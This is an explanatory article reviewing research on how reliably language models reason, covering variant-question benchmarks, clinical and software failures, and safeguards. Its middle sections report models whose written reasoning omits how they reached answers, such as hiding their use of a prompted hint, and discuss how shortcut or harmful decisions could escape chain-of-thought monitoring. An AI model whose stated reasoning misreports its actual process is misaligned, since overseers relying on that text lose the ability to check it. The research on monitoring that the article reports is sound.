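*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change names, wording or layout. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times.

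The researchers estimated the stricter score from six answers per question. If c of the six are right, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With six right answers the chance is 1, and with five it is 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score, so one wrong answer out of 24 is enough to cut it from 1 to one third.

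| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra failed the same few questions nearly every time. If its errors had been independent, with each answer 97.8% likely to be right, Astra would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time, much less often than it did. Asking those questions again would not help, and a consistent wrong answer could easily look reliable. Flash-Lite's errors varied more, so retries helped it.

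Asking close variants of a question can expose errors that repeating the same question misses. Greedy choice, which is right on most three-number lists, would fail any family of variants that included 4, 5, 4. In most families where one of the top 12 models made a mistake, it got only one of the four questions wrong. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In a family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. There were 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variant and 11 on the other three combined. A shared shortcut that works on three variants and fails on the fourth would produce this pattern, but so would a harder-to-read picture in the fourth.

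Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because the best ones can solve almost every family of tasks at least once. This is weak evidence of ability, since a model needs only one right answer in 16 tries across four questions, and it could get that answer by taking a shortcut.

Most errors had little to do with shortcuts. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. In 8%, the model either missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question, or accepted a false premise. An AI judge assigned these causes, so the shares are approximate. More reasoning helped much more on mathematical and algorithmic tasks than on vision tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, the share of mathematical and algorithmic families in which it got all 16 tries right rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. On vision,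 the share rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

The researchers chose questions that earlier models had failed, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. The scores also don't show that people are more reliable. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, fewer than the best models did, and nobody tested them on repeats or variants.

### Unacknowledged leaps in written reasoning

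In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested whether reading a model's reasoning can reveal that a right answer came from a shortcut. They used 215 problems from the Putnam, a hard American mathematics competition, leaving out those with easily guessable answers, and examined only solutions with the right final answer. A language model picked out the steps that each solution depended on and flagged any that were clearly illogical but not acknowledged as such in the solution. The researchers then read the flagged solutions themselves.

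One problem is to find every positive whole number n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning off, tried one example for n = 2, which did not satisfy the equation. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards.

A proof has to cover every possible a, b and c. For n = 2, it can use the fact that a square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3. The two sides of the equation can then be equal only if 3 divides both a and c, which means 3 must divide b too. Dividing all three numbers by 3 gives a smaller solution, and repeating this would give an endless sequence of smaller positive whole numbers, which is impossible. Claude's answer is right, but its solution contains nothing like this argument.

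Reasoning models took such leaps about 17 percentage points less often than the other models. When the researchers had the models solve the affected problems again, 65% of the new solutions contained a leap, compared with 18.8% overall, so the leaps were not random slips. In separate conversations, the strongest models also recognised their own leaps as illogical. Memorised answers can't explain every case, because leaps also appeared on the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training data ended. A model could instead have guessed the pattern from small cases.

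A careful reader can reject Claude's proof because the gap is visible, but the text doesn't show where the answer came from. Shortcuts are harder to spot when the reasoning looks sound. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added a suggested answer to the prompt. When the models used this hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A model's explanation can also be coherent but describe a different method from the one it used, as with 36 + 59. Barez and colleagues argue that detecting this mismatch requires examining the network's internals.

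Changing the question is often more practical. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then asked the reverse. In their examples, the model correctly answered "no" to the first question by comparing hemispheres. It also answered "no" to the second, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The two answers contradict each other, though each looks reasonable by itself. Across 4,834 such pairs, GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself on 13.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning did so on 0.04%.

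*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also uses altered prompts and reports written reasoning that leaves out important parts of a model's decision. In its tests on Qwen3-8B, tools for interpreting the network's internal states did not improve on the predictions a reader could make from the transcript alone. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for rejecting answers than for confirming them.

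### What limits on latent reasoning mean for monitoring

Some safety methods depend on a person or another model reading the chain of thought for signs of errors or harmful plans. Xu and colleagues argue that their depth ceiling supports this monitoring, because a model that can't plan deeply inside the network has to write its plan down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make a related argument that does not depend on what models learn. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable step. They also calculate upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models, which have to use the text for any longer computation.

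The argument works best for long procedures, such as tracking 1,000 room swaps. It gives much less assurance about shortcuts, because they need little computation. A greedy choice may take one comparison and a memorised link one lookup, so a model can use either without writing anything. It can also make a harmful decision this way if the decision needs no elaborate plan.

The depth ceiling is also less fixed than Xu and colleagues suggest, because training on a mixture of depths raises it and looping may let newer models do more steps without writing them out. They also acknowledge a difference between tasks for which a model needs written steps and tasks for which it only tends to write them, and training could remove that tendency.

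*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a model's internal states usually explain its reasoning better than its text does, though the text can matter more when a task forces explicit steps. Researchers can still monitor reasoning that happens in internal states, either with probes or by translating the states into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) studied models built to reason this way and found that they were not always harder to monitor. The result depended on the task and the monitor.

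### Software and medicine

Models also have trouble with chains of dependent steps in practical work. Attarwala, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) asked six models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to turn plain-English rules about a software system into a formal language. The prompt described the system as a diagram of object types and the links between them. One rule was that only department managers can work less than five hours on a project. To express it, a model has to follow links from the work record to the employee, then to the department, then to its manager. Claude's answer used a link that was not available from the work record.

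| Links to follow in a row | Correct rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | 76.9% |
| 1 | 71.9% |
| 2 | 46.7% |
| 3 | 6.3% |

The last figure covers only seven rules, and rules with more links may be harder in other ways. The researchers also limited each output to 1,500 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length. They found little sign that the models were only matching words in the rule to words in the diagram. The results therefore show that long chains are risky in this work, but are not good evidence that the models took a shortcut.

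In medicine, models that score high on exams can still make serious omissions. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on cases written by practising clinicians. All three models failed the same 55 of the 108 criteria that the clinicians considered critical, though they did well on trivial ones. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), ten models averaged 0.976 out of 1 on safety but 0.543 on clinical reasoning and 0.236 on evidence-based decisions. Some criteria required the model to name a supporting source, so a low score may partly reflect missing citations.

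*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) links failures on patient records to the number of hops in the question. The researchers labelled 313 questions by hop count before testing any model, so the results could not influence the labels. They also checked whether truncating long records had hurt performance more on questions with more hops.

Neither these three experiments nor the brain-scan diagnoses show whether the models used shortcuts, because a model can also fail when it lacks knowledge or loses track of a detail. Altering the questions would help separate these causes. *Beyond Accuracy*, a clinical paper with the same title as the one on multiplying long numbers, argues for testing whether a model's advice stays the same when someone adds irrelevant details. For example, a tester could take a familiar case normally treated with penicillin and add a severe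 penicillin allergy, which should change the answer, or change the patient's home town, which should not. A model that recommends penicillin every time has probably recognised the familiar case and missed the allergy.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Varied test problems | Cues that stop working when names, order or details change | Shortcuts that work on every variant in the test |
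| Executable reasoning | Answers that do not follow from the written steps | Wrong steps, and steps that the model wrote to fit an answer it already had |
| Tools and code | Slips in long calculations and searches | Misread questions and unsuitable algorithms |
| Independent checking | Invalid proof steps, or programs that give wrong results on test cases | A formal statement that differs from the intended one, and cases outside the tests |

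*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) tested executable reasoning on four models with two to four billion parameters. The models learned to write each solution as a computation graph, which a program ran to get the answer. For 7 × 49, the graph would contain the two numbers and a multiplication. A graph containing only 343 would give the same answer, so the researchers also rewarded intermediate values that matched a reference solution.

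One test used school word problems with new definitions of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which made any memorised answers wrong. The graph method averaged 35%, compared with 24% for models trained on ordinary written solutions and 8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, however, it scored 19%, while ordinary reinforcement learning scored 61%. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that models can solve many of those problems from memory, and their check for memorised material supports this. But competition problems often need algebra or geometry that is hard to express as a chain of arithmetic operations, so the format may also have lowered the graph method's score.

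The evidence for using code is stronger, and it includes Sol's results on deep circuits. But a tool that shows only one neighbourhood of a graph at a time helps much less than a program that searches the whole graph.

Independent checking protects best when the task has a precise statement, as the Yang–Mills proof did once the committee had settled on the right tests. But code, executable graphs and proof checkers all start from a formal version of the problem, and none of them can verify that this version is the intended one. To keep a model's misreading out of the tests, Attarwala and colleagues wrote two test cases by hand for each rule, one that satisfied it and one that broke it, and confirmed them against a reference solution. These tests caught rules that were valid code but had the wrong meaning, although two cases per rule will still miss some errors.
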